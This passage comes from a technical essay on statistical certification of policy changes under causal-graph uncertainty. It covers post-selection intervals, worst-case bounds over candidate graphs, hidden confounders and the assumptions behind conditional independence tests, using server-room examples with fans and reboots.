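Here γ is any number between 0 and α. The noise limits how much any one observation can influence the choice, a property called differential privacy. This limits how strongly the choice can favour graphs that look good by chance. With n = 500, ε = 0.05, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the stricter rate is about 0.0035, and the interval is about 1.5 times as wide as usual.

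This width doesn't depend on the number of candidates. Dividing α by that number would also be valid, but with all 29,281 possible graphs on five variables as candidates, the interval would be 2.4 times as wide. The noisy method gives narrower intervals but chooses the graph less accurately. Still, at equal interval width, it was better than sample splitting at finding the true graph among five candidates in almost every setting.

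The guarantee, however, covers a quantity that the chosen graph defines. The graph determines which variables the analyst adjusts for, and the interval covers the value that regression would converge to with unlimited data. If the graph is wrong, that value may not be the causal effect of the action.

Suppose the operator is considering running the cooling fans faster. In the log, high fan speed goes with high power draw, and high power draw slows the machines down. One explanation is that busy machines draw more power and the control system responds by speeding up the fans. Power draw is then a common cause of fan speed and output, and the analyst must adjust for it. The other explanation is that the fans themselves draw the power. The slowdown is then part of the fans' effect, and adjusting for power draw would hide it. With the numbers used below, one extra unit of fan speed changes output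 by +1 under the first explanation and by −0.5 under the second. If the algorithm picks the graph for the first explanation but the second is true, the corrected interval covers +1 with the promised probability, and the operator speeds up the fans and loses output.

### Deleting arrows only on evidence

One partial remedy is to change which mistakes the graph search tends to make. The PC algorithm connects every pair of variables, then deletes a connection whenever a conditional independence test fails to find dependence. *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (Malinsky, 2024) reverses this test, as a certificate of independence requires, so the algorithm deletes a connection only if the data reject an association of at least some tolerance t.

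His implementation is for Gaussian variables, where two variables are independent given a set S exactly when their partial correlation is zero. Let r be the estimated partial correlation and z(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), a standard transformation that makes its sampling error nearly normal. At an error rate of 5%, the rule is to delete if

|z(r)| ≤ z(t) − 1.645/√(n − |S| − 3)

The table compares this with the usual test for t = 0.1 and an empty S.

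| Observations | Usual test deletes if r is within | Reversed test deletes if r is within |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±0.139 | never |
| 1,000 | ±0.062 | ±0.048 |
| 10,000 | ±0.020 | ±0.084 |

The usual test deletes most readily when it has the least data. The reversed test can't delete anything with fewer than 272 observations.

Wrongly including an arrow is safer than wrongly omitting one, because an extra arrow only allows for an effect that may be zero. Malinsky proves a version of this for adjustment. If a graph contains every arrow of the true graph, and possibly others, then any valid adjustment set in the larger graph is also valid in the true one. The extra arrows make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. If the graph lacks a true arrow, an analyst relying on it may fail to adjust for a common cause.

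The reversed test doesn't yet give a certificate. The PC algorithm deletes a connection as soon as one of its many tests favours deletion, so the probability of deleting a true arrow can be well above 5% unless that 5% is divided among the tests. The tolerance also leaves some bias, which the certificate has to allow for. If all variables have variance one, ignoring a common cause that has a correlation of 0.1 with the action shifts the estimated effect by a tenth of that cause's own effect on the outcome. Outside the Gaussian case, variables can be strongly dependent even when their partial correlation is near zero, as in the construction that hides information in distant digits. Malinsky describes versions of the test for other measures of association, but each detects only some kinds of dependence.

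### Keeping the worst bound

Malinsky's theorem also requires the arrows in the larger graph to point the right way. In the fan example, both graphs connect the same pairs of variables and differ only in the direction of one arrow, so a cautious rule for deletion doesn't help. The full version of the fourth view therefore keeps a list of graphs.

1. Fix a new policy, using other data, and list the candidate graphs.
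2. For each graph G, compute a lower bound L(G) on the new policy's improvement over the baseline. If G is the true graph, this bound must exceed the true improvement with probability at most δ.
3. Certify the policy only if the smallest of these bounds is at least −ζ.

To prove this, suppose the true graph G* is on the list and the certificate is wrong, so the true improvement is below −ζ. Because the policy passed, every bound on the list is at least −ζ, including L(G*). So L(G*) exceeds the true improvement, which happens with probability at most δ.

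This argument does not depend on the number of graphs, so δ need not be divided among them. The bounds from false graphs may be badly wrong, but they can only block a certificate. If an algorithm instead picks a single graph, an error in any graph's bound can affect the result.

The operator may also use the log to rule out graphs, but the chance of ruling out the true graph then counts toward the certificate's allowed error probability. Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024), in *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*, build intervals along these lines. They run the PC algorithm many times, adding random noise to its test statistics each time, and discard any output that isn't a consistent graph. They then take the union of the intervals from the remaining graphs. Unlike the interval of Gradu and colleagues, this union covers the true effect. But the guarantee is only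 pointwise, so it doesn't tell the operator how large a sample is needed to rely on it.

The list can be much shorter than the number of possible graphs suggests, which is about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten variables. Suppose the outcome is known to come last and there are no hidden variables. Every graph, including the true one, is then part of some graph in which all pairs are connected, where the right variables to adjust for are those that come before the action. By Malinsky's theorem, the same set is valid in the true graph. Since any subset of the other eight variables might come before the action, 2⁸ = 256 regressions cover every possible graph. But fully connected graphs imply no independences, so the data can never rule one out, and none of the 256 bounds can be dropped.

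### What honesty costs

In *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, Zhao (2026) determines how much precision is lost by covering every graph in linear models with Gaussian noise and no hidden variables. The user knows which pairs of variables may be connected but not all the directions. An interval is honest if its coverage holds for every graph and distribution in the class. Zhao defines the "price of honesty" as the worst-case ratio, over the class, of the honest interval's expected length to that of the best interval for someone who knows the true graph.

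Zhao's main example has the same form as the fan problem. Let X be fan speed, Z power draw and Y output, and let W be a timer that also changes the fan speed. The two candidate graphs are:

- Common cause: X = wW + aZ + noise, and Y = βX + bZ + noise. The effect of X on Y is β.
- Mediator: X = wW + noise, Z = aX + noise, and Y = βX + bZ + noise. The effect of X on Y is β + ab, because part of it passes through Z.

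The timer allows the data to distinguish the two structures. It has no connection with power draw if power draw is a common cause, but affects it through the fans if power draw is a mediator.

Suppose first that the link between fan speed and power draw is weak, so a is close to zero. The data may not determine the link's direction, but the two effects differ only by ab, which is also close to zero. The timer's association with power draw is roughly wa, which becomes detectable once a is a few times larger than 1/(w√n). Until then, the two effects differ by at most a few times b/(w√n). That limit shrinks at the same rate as ordinary sampling error, so the honest interval is longer only by a bounded factor. Zhao calls such a weak arrow benign.

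Now suppose the weak arrow is the one from the timer to the fans. If w = 0, the timer gives no information about direction, and the two graphs can produce the same data even though their effects differ by ab. For example, let β = 1, b = −1.5 and, in the mediator graph, a = 1, with all noise variances equal to one. The effect is then −0.5. A common-cause model with a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 1, and suitably adjusted noise, gives the same joint distribution but an effect of +1. An honest 95% interval must contain each effect at least 95% of the time, so it contains both at least 90% of the time. Whenever it contains both, its length is at least 1.5, so its expected length is at least 1.35 however much data is collected.

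Someone who knows that the mediator graph is true gets an interval that shrinks like 1/√n.

| Observations | Interval with known graph | Honest interval, at least | Ratio, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 1.35 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.071 | 1.35 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0071 | 1.35 | 191 |

The ratio grows like √n because the known-graph interval keeps shrinking and the honest one can't. Zhao calls this kind of weak arrow malignant. One formula covers both cases. If |w| is at least λ, |a| at most A and |b| at most B, and the noise variances have only loose limits, then the shortest possible honest interval has a worst-case length of the order of

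1/√n + B · min{ 1/(λ√n), A }

With a strong timer, both terms shrink together. As λ approaches zero, the second term stays at AB.

For larger graphs, Zhao gives a test that uses only the graph. It deletes the weak arrow and checks whether the remaining graph, together with all the graphs that imply the same independences, still determines the effect. If not, the arrow is malignant. In an intermediate case, the effect is determined at the point where the arrow vanishes but not nearby. In both cases, the penalty for requiring a certificate to hold under every structure the data leave open grows like √n. Zhao classified all 26,988 combinations of a five-variable graph and a weak arrow, given only that the outcome comes last. About 53% were malignant, 16% were intermediate and 31% were benign. In 97% of the benign cases, the penalty disappears in the limit.

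In simulations with 500 to 8,000 observations, Zhao compared the usual practice of picking one graph with a method that rules out the graphs the data contradict and reports one interval spanning the rest. Near malignant arrows, nominal 95% intervals from the single chosen graph had coverage as low as 25%. The second method kept its coverage, but its intervals were typically about four times the known-graph length with 500 observations and ten times with 8,000. Near benign arrows, they were typically only 11% longer than the known-graph intervals, because the method uses part of its allowed error to rule graphs out. Without that step, the typical ratio to the known-graph length near benign arrows rose from 2.35 to 4.61 as the sample grew, so an operator who wants a useful bound can't keep every graph.

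These results apply near a distribution with one weak arrow, or in some cases two. If the user allows any arrow to be weak, a single malignant one makes the overall penalty grow like √n. The method also has to go through every candidate graph, so it works only for small problems.

### From an interval to a certificate

Zhao also shows that most of the extra length near malignant arrows comes from requiring a single interval. The union of the intervals from all the candidate graphs is honest, and its total length stays within a fixed multiple of the known-graph length. In the fan example with 10,000 observations, the union is one short interval around −0.5 and another around +1, with a total length of about 0.13. A single interval covering both must also include the values between them, such as 0.3, which neither graph allows.

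The gap doesn't help with certification, because a certificate needs only a lower bound and the union has the same lowest point as the single interval. Zhao considers only two-sided intervals, but the same reasoning covers the one-sided case. Suppose L is a valid lower bound. If the mediator graph is true, L must be at most −0.5 with probability at least 1 − δ. The common-cause graph produces the same data, so L is just as likely to be at most −0.5 when the true effect is +1. The probability that the operator gets a certificate that faster fans do no harm is therefore at most δ, however long the log. If the timer has a slight influence, so that the two graphs give slightly different data, this probability can rise by at most the size of that difference.

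A certificate, however, doesn't need a precise estimate of the effect. If b is −0.5 instead of −1.5, power draw slows the machines less, and the two possible effects are +1 and +0.5. The arrow from the timer is still malignant and a single honest interval still can't shrink below a fixed length, but faster fans help under both graphs. With 100 observations, the lower bound under the mediator graph is typically about 0.32, so the policy passes. The minimum length of an honest interval can therefore overstate what a certificate loses. The certificate is lost entirely if the policy is harmful under the least favourable graph, but there may be no loss if the policy is safe under every graph.

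An operator who controls a malignant arrow can also make it easier to detect by strengthening it. In the first version of the example, with w = 0.05, it takes about 8,400 observations to detect the timer's association with power draw 90% of the time, using a test at the 5% level. If the operator programs the timer to vary the fans much more, so that w = 1, about 27 are enough. As with the held-out test, deliberately varying the baseline helps the certificate more than collecting a longer log.

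The fan problem is about the direction of an arrow. In the nine-machine ring, the order of events in time settles the directions, and the candidate graphs differ only in which arrows are missing. The data never rule out the densest graph, where every machine may affect every other, because it can reproduce any distribution that a sparser graph can. Its lower bound is essentially that of an algorithm that ignores structure, and the fourth view allows no higher bound because the certificate must hold under every candidate. Taken literally, the rule protects the operator from a wrong structure by giving up the savings that made structure attractive. The densest graph also gives no information about reboots that the log never contains.

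To recover some of the savings, the operator has to limit the strength of the unwanted arrows instead of ruling them out. For instance, if the data show that machine 2 changes machine 5's chances by at most 0.1, the certificate can allow for an influence of that size. This brings the fourth view close to the first, since Simão and Spaan's tolerance ε has the same role. But the limit applies only to configurations in the log, so extending it to the missing reboots remains an assumption.

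### Faithfulness and cancelling paths

Using data to rule out a graph usually requires assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the distribution reflects a missing arrow rather than two influences that happen to cancel. In the mediator graph, suppose that one unit of fan speed directly raises output by 1.5 and lowers it by 1.5 through power draw. Fan speed and output are then uncorrelated, and a learner that assumes faithfulness would leave out the arrow between them. If the operator later installs a larger power supply, so that power draw no longer matters, each unit of fan speed will raise output by 1.5, an effect that the learned graph excludes.

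Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but near-cancellation causes much the same trouble with any finite log. Faithfulness lets a learner eventually get the effect right for each distribution. But as Zhao recounts, Robins and colleagues proved in 2003 that no sample size is large enough for all distributions, and that no consistent confidence intervals exist. This holds if there may be hidden common causes, and even without them if the order of the variables is unknown.

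One response is to assume strong faithfulness, meaning that every nonzero partial correlation exceeds some margin. Kalisch and Bühlmann proved in 2007 that the PC algorithm is uniformly reliable under this assumption. But in 2013 Uhler and colleagues showed that the required margins exclude a large part of the parameter space. Malinsky adds that near-violations may be especially common in dense graphs.

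Zhao uses a weaker condition, k-triangle-faithfulness, which applies only to triangles, sets of three variables that are all connected to one another. Within a triangle, an arrow of a given strength must leave a partial correlation of at least k times that strength. Arrows may be arbitrarily weak, but strong arrows may not be almost perfectly cancelled. Even this condition doesn't reduce the difficulty that malignant arrows cause, and the user has to choose k, which can't be learned from the data.

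### Hidden common causes

So far the log has included every relevant variable. Suppose the operator decides whether to reboot a faulty machine partly by its sound, which is not logged. The operator reboots half of the machines. Of these, 80% work afterwards, compared with 60% of the others, so the baseline's success rate is 70%. What would the success rate be if the operator rebooted every faulty machine?

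Half the machines in the log were rebooted, and those that then worked make up 40% of all cases. For the other half, the log shows only what happened without a reboot. The operator may have left those machines alone because they sounded as if a reboot would ruin them. The success rate of the new policy, which reboots every machine, could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and more data of this kind would not narrow the range. Statisticians call such a value partially identified.

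Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim (2024), in *Towards Safe Policy Learning under Partial Identifiability*, build a learning method on such bounds. Like the fourth view, it takes the worst case over every model that fits the data, and it looks for a policy whose worst case is at least as good as the baseline. If c is what the log records about a situation and each decision simply succeeds or fails, the worst-case value of a policy π, given only the log, is

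Σ π(x | c) · P(x, success, c)

summed over actions x and situations c. The baseline's value is the same sum without the factor π(x | c). Since that factor is never greater than one, the worst case can never exceed the baseline's value. So with unlimited hidden causes, a log alone can't certify any strict improvement.

Randomised experiments can help, even if they record fewer variables than the log. Joshi and colleagues consider two groups of variables that the log records together, while each experiment records only one of them. For example, one experiment might give an action's overall success rate among patients of a certain age. Subtracting the most that patients with other blood pressures could have contributed leaves a lower bound for those with the blood pressure of interest. In a constructed example where the true probability was 0.81, the log alone gave a lower bound of 0.405. Adding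 one experiment raised it to 0.765, and adding both raised it to 0.805. Joshi and colleagues also prove that no better bound is possible without further assumptions.

When the patients' state of consciousness was hidden in data from a large trial of aspirin after stroke, the learned policies did better than the policy that produced the data. But Joshi and colleagues treat the estimated bounds as exact, ignoring sampling error. To turn their method into a certificate, a user would have to replace each estimated probability with a confidence limit and divide δ among the limits.

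Without an experiment, the user can state a limit on how much the hidden cause matters. Kallus and Zhou's 2018 method for learning from such a log chooses the policy with the best worst-case improvement over the baseline. In the reboot example, a stated limit can make a certificate possible. Suppose that always rebooting would succeed in exactly 70% of cases, the same as the baseline, and fail in the other 30%. The log contains failed reboots in 10% of cases, so the operator must have rebooted only a third of the machines for which rebooting would fail. The odds of a reboot, which are even overall, must have been one to two for those machines. If the user assumes that the unrecorded sound never changes the odds by more than a factor of two, always rebooting is at least as good as the baseline, apart from sampling error. With a limit of 1.5, its success rate is at least 75%.

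No one can confirm such a limit from the log, because the log doesn't contain the sound. But people who know the operator can argue about whether what the operator hears changes the odds by less than a factor of two, and they can use the calculation to see how large a factor would overturn the certificate.

### When the true graph is not on the list

The proof for the worst-case rule requires the list to include the true graph, or at least a graph whose lower bound is valid for the true effect. By Malinsky's theorem, a denser graph with the right directions qualifies. So does a graph whose bound happens to be too pessimistic. If the list contains no such graph, the proof gives no guarantee at level δ.

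Sometimes the data contradict every candidate, which serves as a warning. Zhao found that the method can rule out the true graph when k is too large. In the simulations, it then returned an empty set rather than a wrong interval, though Zhao has no guarantee that it always will. An operator should treat an empty set as a reason to keep the baseline. This rule has to be explicit because the minimum of an empty set is, by convention, plus infinity, so a program that only compares the minimum with −ζ would then certify anything.

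A hidden common cause may be undetectable from the data. Suppose a busy season raises both fan speed X and output Y, but the log doesn't record the season. Let X = H + noise and Y = −0.5X + 2H + noise, where H is the season's influence, and H and both noise terms have variance one. Each unit of fan speed lowers output by 0.5, but a regression of Y on X converges to +0.5. A graph with a single arrow from X to Y fits the data perfectly, so no test on these two variables can reject it. If every graph on the list leaves out the season, they may all imply that faster fans raise output, and the operator may take this agreement as a sign that the certificate is robust.

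## Whether the assumptions that make independence testable can be justified

A log can look the same whether an assumption is true or false, as with the busy season that nobody recorded. The theorem of Shah and Peters shows that this problem is unavoidable when the conditioning variable Z is continuous, and every way around it adds an assumption about the distribution. If only the log supports that assumption, δ has to include the risk that the assumption is false, which usually nobody can calculate. Each assumption should therefore be judged by whether anyone could know it without the data.

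Whether these assumptions can be justified matters because a graph-learning algorithm relies on many independence tests. If a test misses a dependence, the algorithm deletes a true arrow. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) write in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that the algorithm can also point other arrows the wrong way as a result. They call the correctness of test decisions arguably the most fragile assumption of these algorithms in practice.

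### Few conditioning values

If Z takes only a few values, the analyst can shuffle X within each cell, the group of steps that share a value of Z. But the number of cells doubles with every binary variable in Z. The table assumes that the steps are spread evenly across the cells. Its last column repeats the earlier calculation for machines 2 and 5. It gives the number of steps needed to show, with 95% confidence, that X changes the chances of Y by at most 0.1 in every cell, provided that the estimates agree.

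| Binary variables in Z | Cells | Steps per cell in a log of 100,000 | Steps needed to bound the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 12,500 | 21,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 98 | 4.6 million |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3 | 194 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1 | 7.7 billion |

With 20 variables, about nine in ten steps are alone in their cell, and shuffling a single step does nothing.

It is easy to know whether variables take finitely many values. Someone who writes a software environment, for example, knows which flags and counters make up its state. But as with the ten thermometers, having finitely many values doesn't help if they rarely repeat. Having a small set of conditioning variables helps. The knows-what-it-knows learners of Simão and Spaan keep this set small by capping the number of parents, but the user has to know the cap from another source.

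### A known distribution for X

Suppose a computer decides at random, at each step, whether to reboot machine 5. The computer records the probability of a reboot, which depends on the room temperature. Let X be the decision, Z the temperature and Y whether the machine works at the next step. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditional randomisation test, a method for this situation that Candès and colleagues proposed in 2018.

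1. Compute some measure of how much X helps to predict Y when Z is known.
2. For every step, draw a fake decision from the recorded probability, leave Y and Z as they are, and compute the measure again.
3. Do this 99 times. Reject independence if the real measure is among the five largest of the 100.

If X and Y are independent given Z, the real decisions are one more draw from the same distribution. The measure computed from them is then equally likely to have any rank, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. This holds for a log of any length, even if no temperature appears in it twice. The measure can come from a machine-learning model, and a bad model only makes the test less likely to detect a real dependence.

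AI developers can often use this. A language model chooses its output by sampling from probabilities that it computes, so the developer can record those probabilities and draw fresh samples for the same input. But Z then has to be the whole input. Given only a summary of the input, the distribution of the action is a mixture over all the inputs that share the summary, and nobody knows that mixture. The choice also has to vary. If the model takes the same action nearly every time, the fresh samples nearly always match the real decisions and the test can detect very little.

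Randomised actions also help only with arrows that start at an action. To use them to test whether machine 2 affects machine 5, the operator would have to switch machine 2 off at random. That may be fine on a test rack but is undesirable on a live network.

Without randomisation, someone has to estimate the distribution of X given Z. Earlier work showed that the false-alarm rate can rise by at most the distance between the estimated and the true distribution. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues found this bound too pessimistic for tests that use a predictive model, and derived a smaller one for a test that works like a series of bets. The test starts with one unit of money and bets, at each step, that the model will predict Y better from the real X than from a fake one. If the two variables are conditionally independent and the distribution is correct, the expected amount of money never grows, so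 the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. With an estimated distribution, the false-alarm rate rises by at most

α · [ exp( λ Σ aₙbₙ ) − 1 ]

plus the chance that the assumed limits on aₙ and bₙ fail. Here λ is the size of the bets, aₙ is the error in the estimated distribution at step n, and bₙ is how much the model still relies on X when it should have learned to ignore it. With α = 0.05 and λ = 1, a sum of 0.1 adds about half a percentage point, and a sum of 1 adds 8.6 points.

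The bound shows how accurate the estimate has to be, but it can't be used to check whether an estimate is that accurate, because aₙ is the distance to an unknown distribution. In a test on HIV data, the method raised no false alarm for a mutation thought to have no effect on drug resistance, which is encouraging but is only one case.

### Probabilities that change gradually

If failure probabilities change slowly with temperature, steps at nearly equal temperatures are almost interchangeable. The local permutation test divides the temperatures into bins and shuffles X within each bin. Kim and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2022, fixed the bins in advance. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (July 2026) analyses an adaptive version, in which the analyst may choose the bins after looking at the temperatures, but not at X or Y. The analyst can, for example, sort the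 log by temperature and pair neighbouring steps.

The new paper proves that, under independence,

Pr(false alarm) ≤ α + 4 Σ (m − 1) · D(X) · D(Y)

where the sum runs over the bins and m is the number of steps in a bin. D(X) is the largest total variation distance between the distributions of X at two temperatures in the bin, meaning the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. D(Y) is the same for Y. Because the two distances are multiplied, it is enough for one of them to be very small. If neither distribution changes by more than L per unit of temperature and no bin is wider than h, the extra error is at most 4nL²h².

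For 1,000 temperatures drawn uniformly at random from a scale of 0 to 1, pairing neighbours adds an average error of about 0.004L². That is 0.4 percentage points when L = 1, 10 points when L = 5, and 40 points when L = 10, which is enough to make the guarantee useless. An L of 10 isn't unusual, since it means a machine could go from never failing to always failing within a tenth of the scale. A thermal cutoff, which shuts a machine down at a set temperature, is even steeper. A few such jumps may do little harm in a large log, because many versions of the test depend on the average difference within pairs.

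Bin size also matters. In one simulation, X and Y both followed a smooth cubic curve in Z, and the largest bins produced false-alarm rates close to 100% in small samples, even though some bins that large satisfy the theory's conditions for validity in the limit. Small bins are much safer and lose little power. In a linear model with a weak dependence, bins of two keep 71% of the best possible test's signal-to-noise ratio, and bins of six keep 91%.

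### Why the data cannot supply the limit

An operator who doesn't know L might try to estimate an upper limit for it from the log. This doesn't work in general.

1. Suppose the failure probability is the same at every temperature, so that L = 0.
2. Now imagine a second server room that differs only within a strip of temperatures so narrow that the log almost certainly has no step in it. Inside the strip, the probability shoots up and comes down again, with a slope of more than 1,000.
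3. Logs from the two rooms look the same, so a procedure that reports a limit below 1,000 for the first room does so almost equally often for the second, where the limit is false.
4. To be wrong at most 5% of the time, it may therefore report such a limit in at most about 5% of logs from the first room. The same argument works for any other number in place of 1,000.

The log can show that a probability changes quickly, but it can't show that it changes slowly everywhere.

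A strip that no step falls into can't cause a false alarm, because the permutation test only needs temperatures that are neighbours in the log to have similar distributions. But the data can't establish that either. X could be a fair coin toss, which has the same distribution at every temperature, or the fortieth binary digit of the temperature, which differs between neighbouring temperatures about half the time. Anyone working with fewer digits sees the same data in both cases. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* proves that the average product of the two distances over neighbouring pairs goes to zero for every distribution as the log grows, but that for any rate there is a distribution for which it shrinks more slowly. The bound on false alarms adds up this product over about n/2 pairs. For the bound to guarantee a valid test even in the limit, the average has to shrink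 faster than 1/n, or faster than 1/√n for many common versions of the test. Without an assumption about the distribution, there is no guarantee that it does.

In 1997, Mark Low proved a classical result of this kind about confidence intervals for a probability density at a single point. If an interval must be valid for every density whose slope is at most L, then, up to a constant factor, it has to be as long for very smooth densities as for the roughest ones allowed. The interval therefore can't adapt to the data by becoming much narrower when the density looks flat.

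The same reasoning applies to the failure probability at one temperature. A bump of height h needs a base of width 2h/L, so about 2hn/L of the logged steps fall under it. Detecting a shift of size h takes roughly 1/h² steps. Bumps smaller than about (L/n)^(1/3) therefore go undetected, and the interval has to allow for them even if the true curve is flat. With L = 1 and a million steps, the interval is around 0.01 long, compared with around 0.001 if the curve were known to be flat. A cautious (large) L therefore always widens the interval, whether or not the true curve is rough.

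The limit on how fast outcome probabilities change with the reading has to come from outside the log. An engineer may know how a component's failure rate responds to heat. For a single decision, a developer can also impose a limit by adding noise to the reading. Suppose the true temperature lies between 0 and 1, and the policy sees only a reading with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Similar readings then come from similar mixtures of true temperatures, so, given the reading and the action, the probability of any outcome that the noise doesn't itself affect changes by at most 1/(4σ²) per unit of the reading. This bound holds whatever the world is like, and it removes any influence of the fortieth digit. But getting the limit down to 1 requires σ = 0.5, half the temperature range, which makes the thermometer nearly useless.

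### Relations that only go one way

*Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (Hore, Soloff and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that larger values of Z never make large values of X less likely. This assumption needs no numerical limit, and it allows the distribution of X to change suddenly as Z increases, as long as it shifts toward larger values.

Suppose X is whether machine 5 fails, Z is the temperature and Y is whether machine 2 is down. Using Y and Z but not X, the analyst pairs cool steps at which machine 2 was down with hot steps at which it was up. If only the temperature matters to machine 5, machine 5 should fail at least as often in the hot step of a pair as in the cool one. Suppose that in 50 pairs machine 5 failed in exactly one of the two steps, and that in 33 of those pairs it failed in the cool step. If heat made no difference, randomly swapping the steps within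 each pair would give 33 or more with probability 0.016, and the probability is even lower if heat makes failures more likely. The analyst can therefore reject independence at the 5% level. Hore and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is correct for every sample size and every choice of pairs.

They recommend the test only where the application supports the assumption, as with smoking and disease or credit scores and loan approval. Such claims are much easier to argue about than a value for L, because people often know the direction of an effect before they know its size. But the claims can still be wrong. If extra fans switch on at 30 degrees, machines may fail less often at 31 than at 29, and the test may report a dependence on machine 2 that doesn't exist. A large drop of this kind may show up in a log, but a log can't rule out small or rapidly alternating ones.

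### Regressions that are accurate enough

The generalised covariance measure of Shah and Peters replaces assumptions about whole distributions with one about prediction. The analyst fits one regression that predicts X from Z and another that predicts Y from Z, and multiplies the two prediction errors at each step:

R = ( x − predicted x ) · ( y − predicted y )

T = √n · (average of R) / (standard deviation of R)

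If independence holds, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so the analyst rejects independence when T is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The main condition is that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors, measured against the true averages given Z, shrinks faster than 1/n. It is enough for each mean squared error to shrink faster than 1/√n, which is fairly slow, and one very accurate regression can make up for a poor one.

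Suppose there are 10,000 steps, the noise in both variables has variance one, and the regressions' mistakes coincide as badly as possible. If each regression is typically off by 0.05, the mistakes shift T by 0.25 and raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 5.7%. The rate rises to 17% if each is off by 0.1, and to 98% if each is off by 0.2.

Whether regressions can be this accurate again depends on smoothness. Shah and Peters require, roughly, that at least one of the true curves has half as many well-behaved derivatives as Z has dimensions. This is a mild condition for a single thermometer, but for ten thermometers it means about five derivatives, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that a curve describing a server room has that many.

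Held-out data can show that one regression is worse than another, but they can't show that the better one is close to the truth, because the measured error is the sum of the noise and the regression's own mistakes. For example, if a machine fails half the time and the regression always predicts 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 whether the failures are pure chance or follow a pattern that the regression has missed.

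### How kernel tests fail on ordinary data

He et al. (December 2025) studied how often kernel tests make such mistakes in problems that nobody designed to be difficult. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are, and its length scale determines how close two values of Z must be to count as similar. The generalised covariance measure is nearly the special case with an infinite length scale, where all values of Z count as the same.

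In the main experiment by He and colleagues, Z was normally distributed, X was the cosine of Z plus a little noise, and Y was the exponential of Z plus a little noise. In the independent version, the two noise terms were unrelated. In the dependent version, their correlation followed a sine wave in Z, changing sign as Z varied and averaging zero. They varied the length scale, the frequency of the wave and the amount of data used to fit the regressions (mainly 200 or 1,000 points), and always tested on 200 further points.

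The false-alarm rate stayed near the intended 5% at every length scale with 1,000 training points, but rose sharply at some length scales with 200. Choosing the length scale to maximise power tended to select those length scales, because the test then responded to traces of the regressions' errors.

The tests missed dependence for a different reason. The generalised covariance measure couldn't detect the sine wave because its positive and negative parts cancel. A kernel test with the usual length scale, taken from the regressions, also missed it often, but the tuned version usually found it.

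A second experiment gave Z three coordinates and used 200 training points and a tuned kernel.

| Which coordinates matter | False alarms (intended: 5%) | Missed dependence |
|---|---|---|
| The same one for X, Y and their dependence | 21% | 0% |
| A different one for each | 10% | 8% |

When both regressions depend on the same coordinate, their errors coincide more, so the test more often reports dependence where there is none. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so the false-alarm rates are uncertain by three or four percentage points.

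A larger test set does not help either. If the regressions stay the same while the test set grows, the test detects their errors more reliably, and the false-alarm rate approaches 100%. An experiment on photographs of faces shows how much the results can depend on the regression. It tested whether one region of a face helps predict a person's age once the rest of the picture is known. With a network pretrained on other images, the tests found no evidence that it does. When He and colleagues trained the same network from scratch, its predictions were less accurate and the p-values fell for every region.

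These problems are milder than the worst cases in the impossibility theorem. Cosines and exponentials are smooth, and 800 more training points were enough to bring the false alarms under control. But the failures have the same form as the theorem's examples, in which the analyst's method misses a pattern in Z. A method can miss any pattern that is too fine for the available data, not just one hidden in the fortieth digit, and with 200 points that includes some ordinary curves. So I don't expect real problems to defeat every test, but it would be rash to assume that the false-alarm rate is 5% because the software was set to 5%.

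### From a valid test to evidence of independence

All the tests for continuous Z can miss a dependence even when their assumptions hold, which matters more to a certificate than false alarms do. In the earlier construction, a reboot either fixes or breaks the machine, depending on a distant digit of the temperature. If the operator reboots on a fair coin toss, the distribution of X given Z is known exactly. The machine works half the time at every temperature, so the distributions of X and Y don't change with Z, and L = 0. A constant relation also counts as one that never decreases, and regressions can estimate a constant very accurately. The example therefore satisfies all the assumptions above, even though at any exact temperature the reboot completely determines whether the machine works.

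In this example, the tests are valid and reject independence only about 5% of the time. The earlier proof that no valid procedure can certify independence used only distributions of this kind, so it still holds under any of these assumptions.

Certifying that the dependence is small requires an assumption about X and Y together, namely that the effect of X on Y changes gradually with Z. Suppose that, with or without a reboot, the machine's chance of working changes with temperature at a rate of at most 0.5 per full temperature range. Within a bin one tenth of the range wide, the effect of a reboot at any temperature is then within 0.1 of the bin's average. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,337 steps for each of the 20 combinations of bin and decision, or about 27,000 in total, are enough to estimate the chance of working for every combination to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. If the estimates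 with and without a reboot agree in every bin, a reboot changes the machine's chance of working by at most 0.2 at any temperature. If the chance could change ten times as fast, the same conclusion would take 100 bins and about 360,000 steps.

An operator who randomises the reboots can also estimate only the average effect over the logged temperatures. If the operator tosses a fair coin at each step and the steps are independent, 877 steps with a reboot and 877 without are enough to estimate this average to within 0.1, without assuming smoothness. The average is often enough to estimate a policy's value, but it doesn't justify removing an arrow from the graph.

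### What a developer can secure in advance

| Assumption | What a developer can secure by design | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Few conditioning values | A small, discrete state in software | Whether the chosen variables include all the parents |
| Known distribution of X | Recorded probabilities for randomised actions | The distribution of anything the developer doesn't randomise |
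| Gradual change | A noisy reading, at a cost in performance | Any limit for hardware, markets or people |
| One-way relation | A rule that the developer wrote | The direction of effects outside the software |
| Accurate regressions | More training data and a better model | Whether the remaining error is small enough |

Randomisation is the most useful of these for an AI developer, because it is easy to do in many systems and gives an exact guarantee. But most of the missing arrows in a learned graph concern how the outside world responds to an action, which the developer has less control over.

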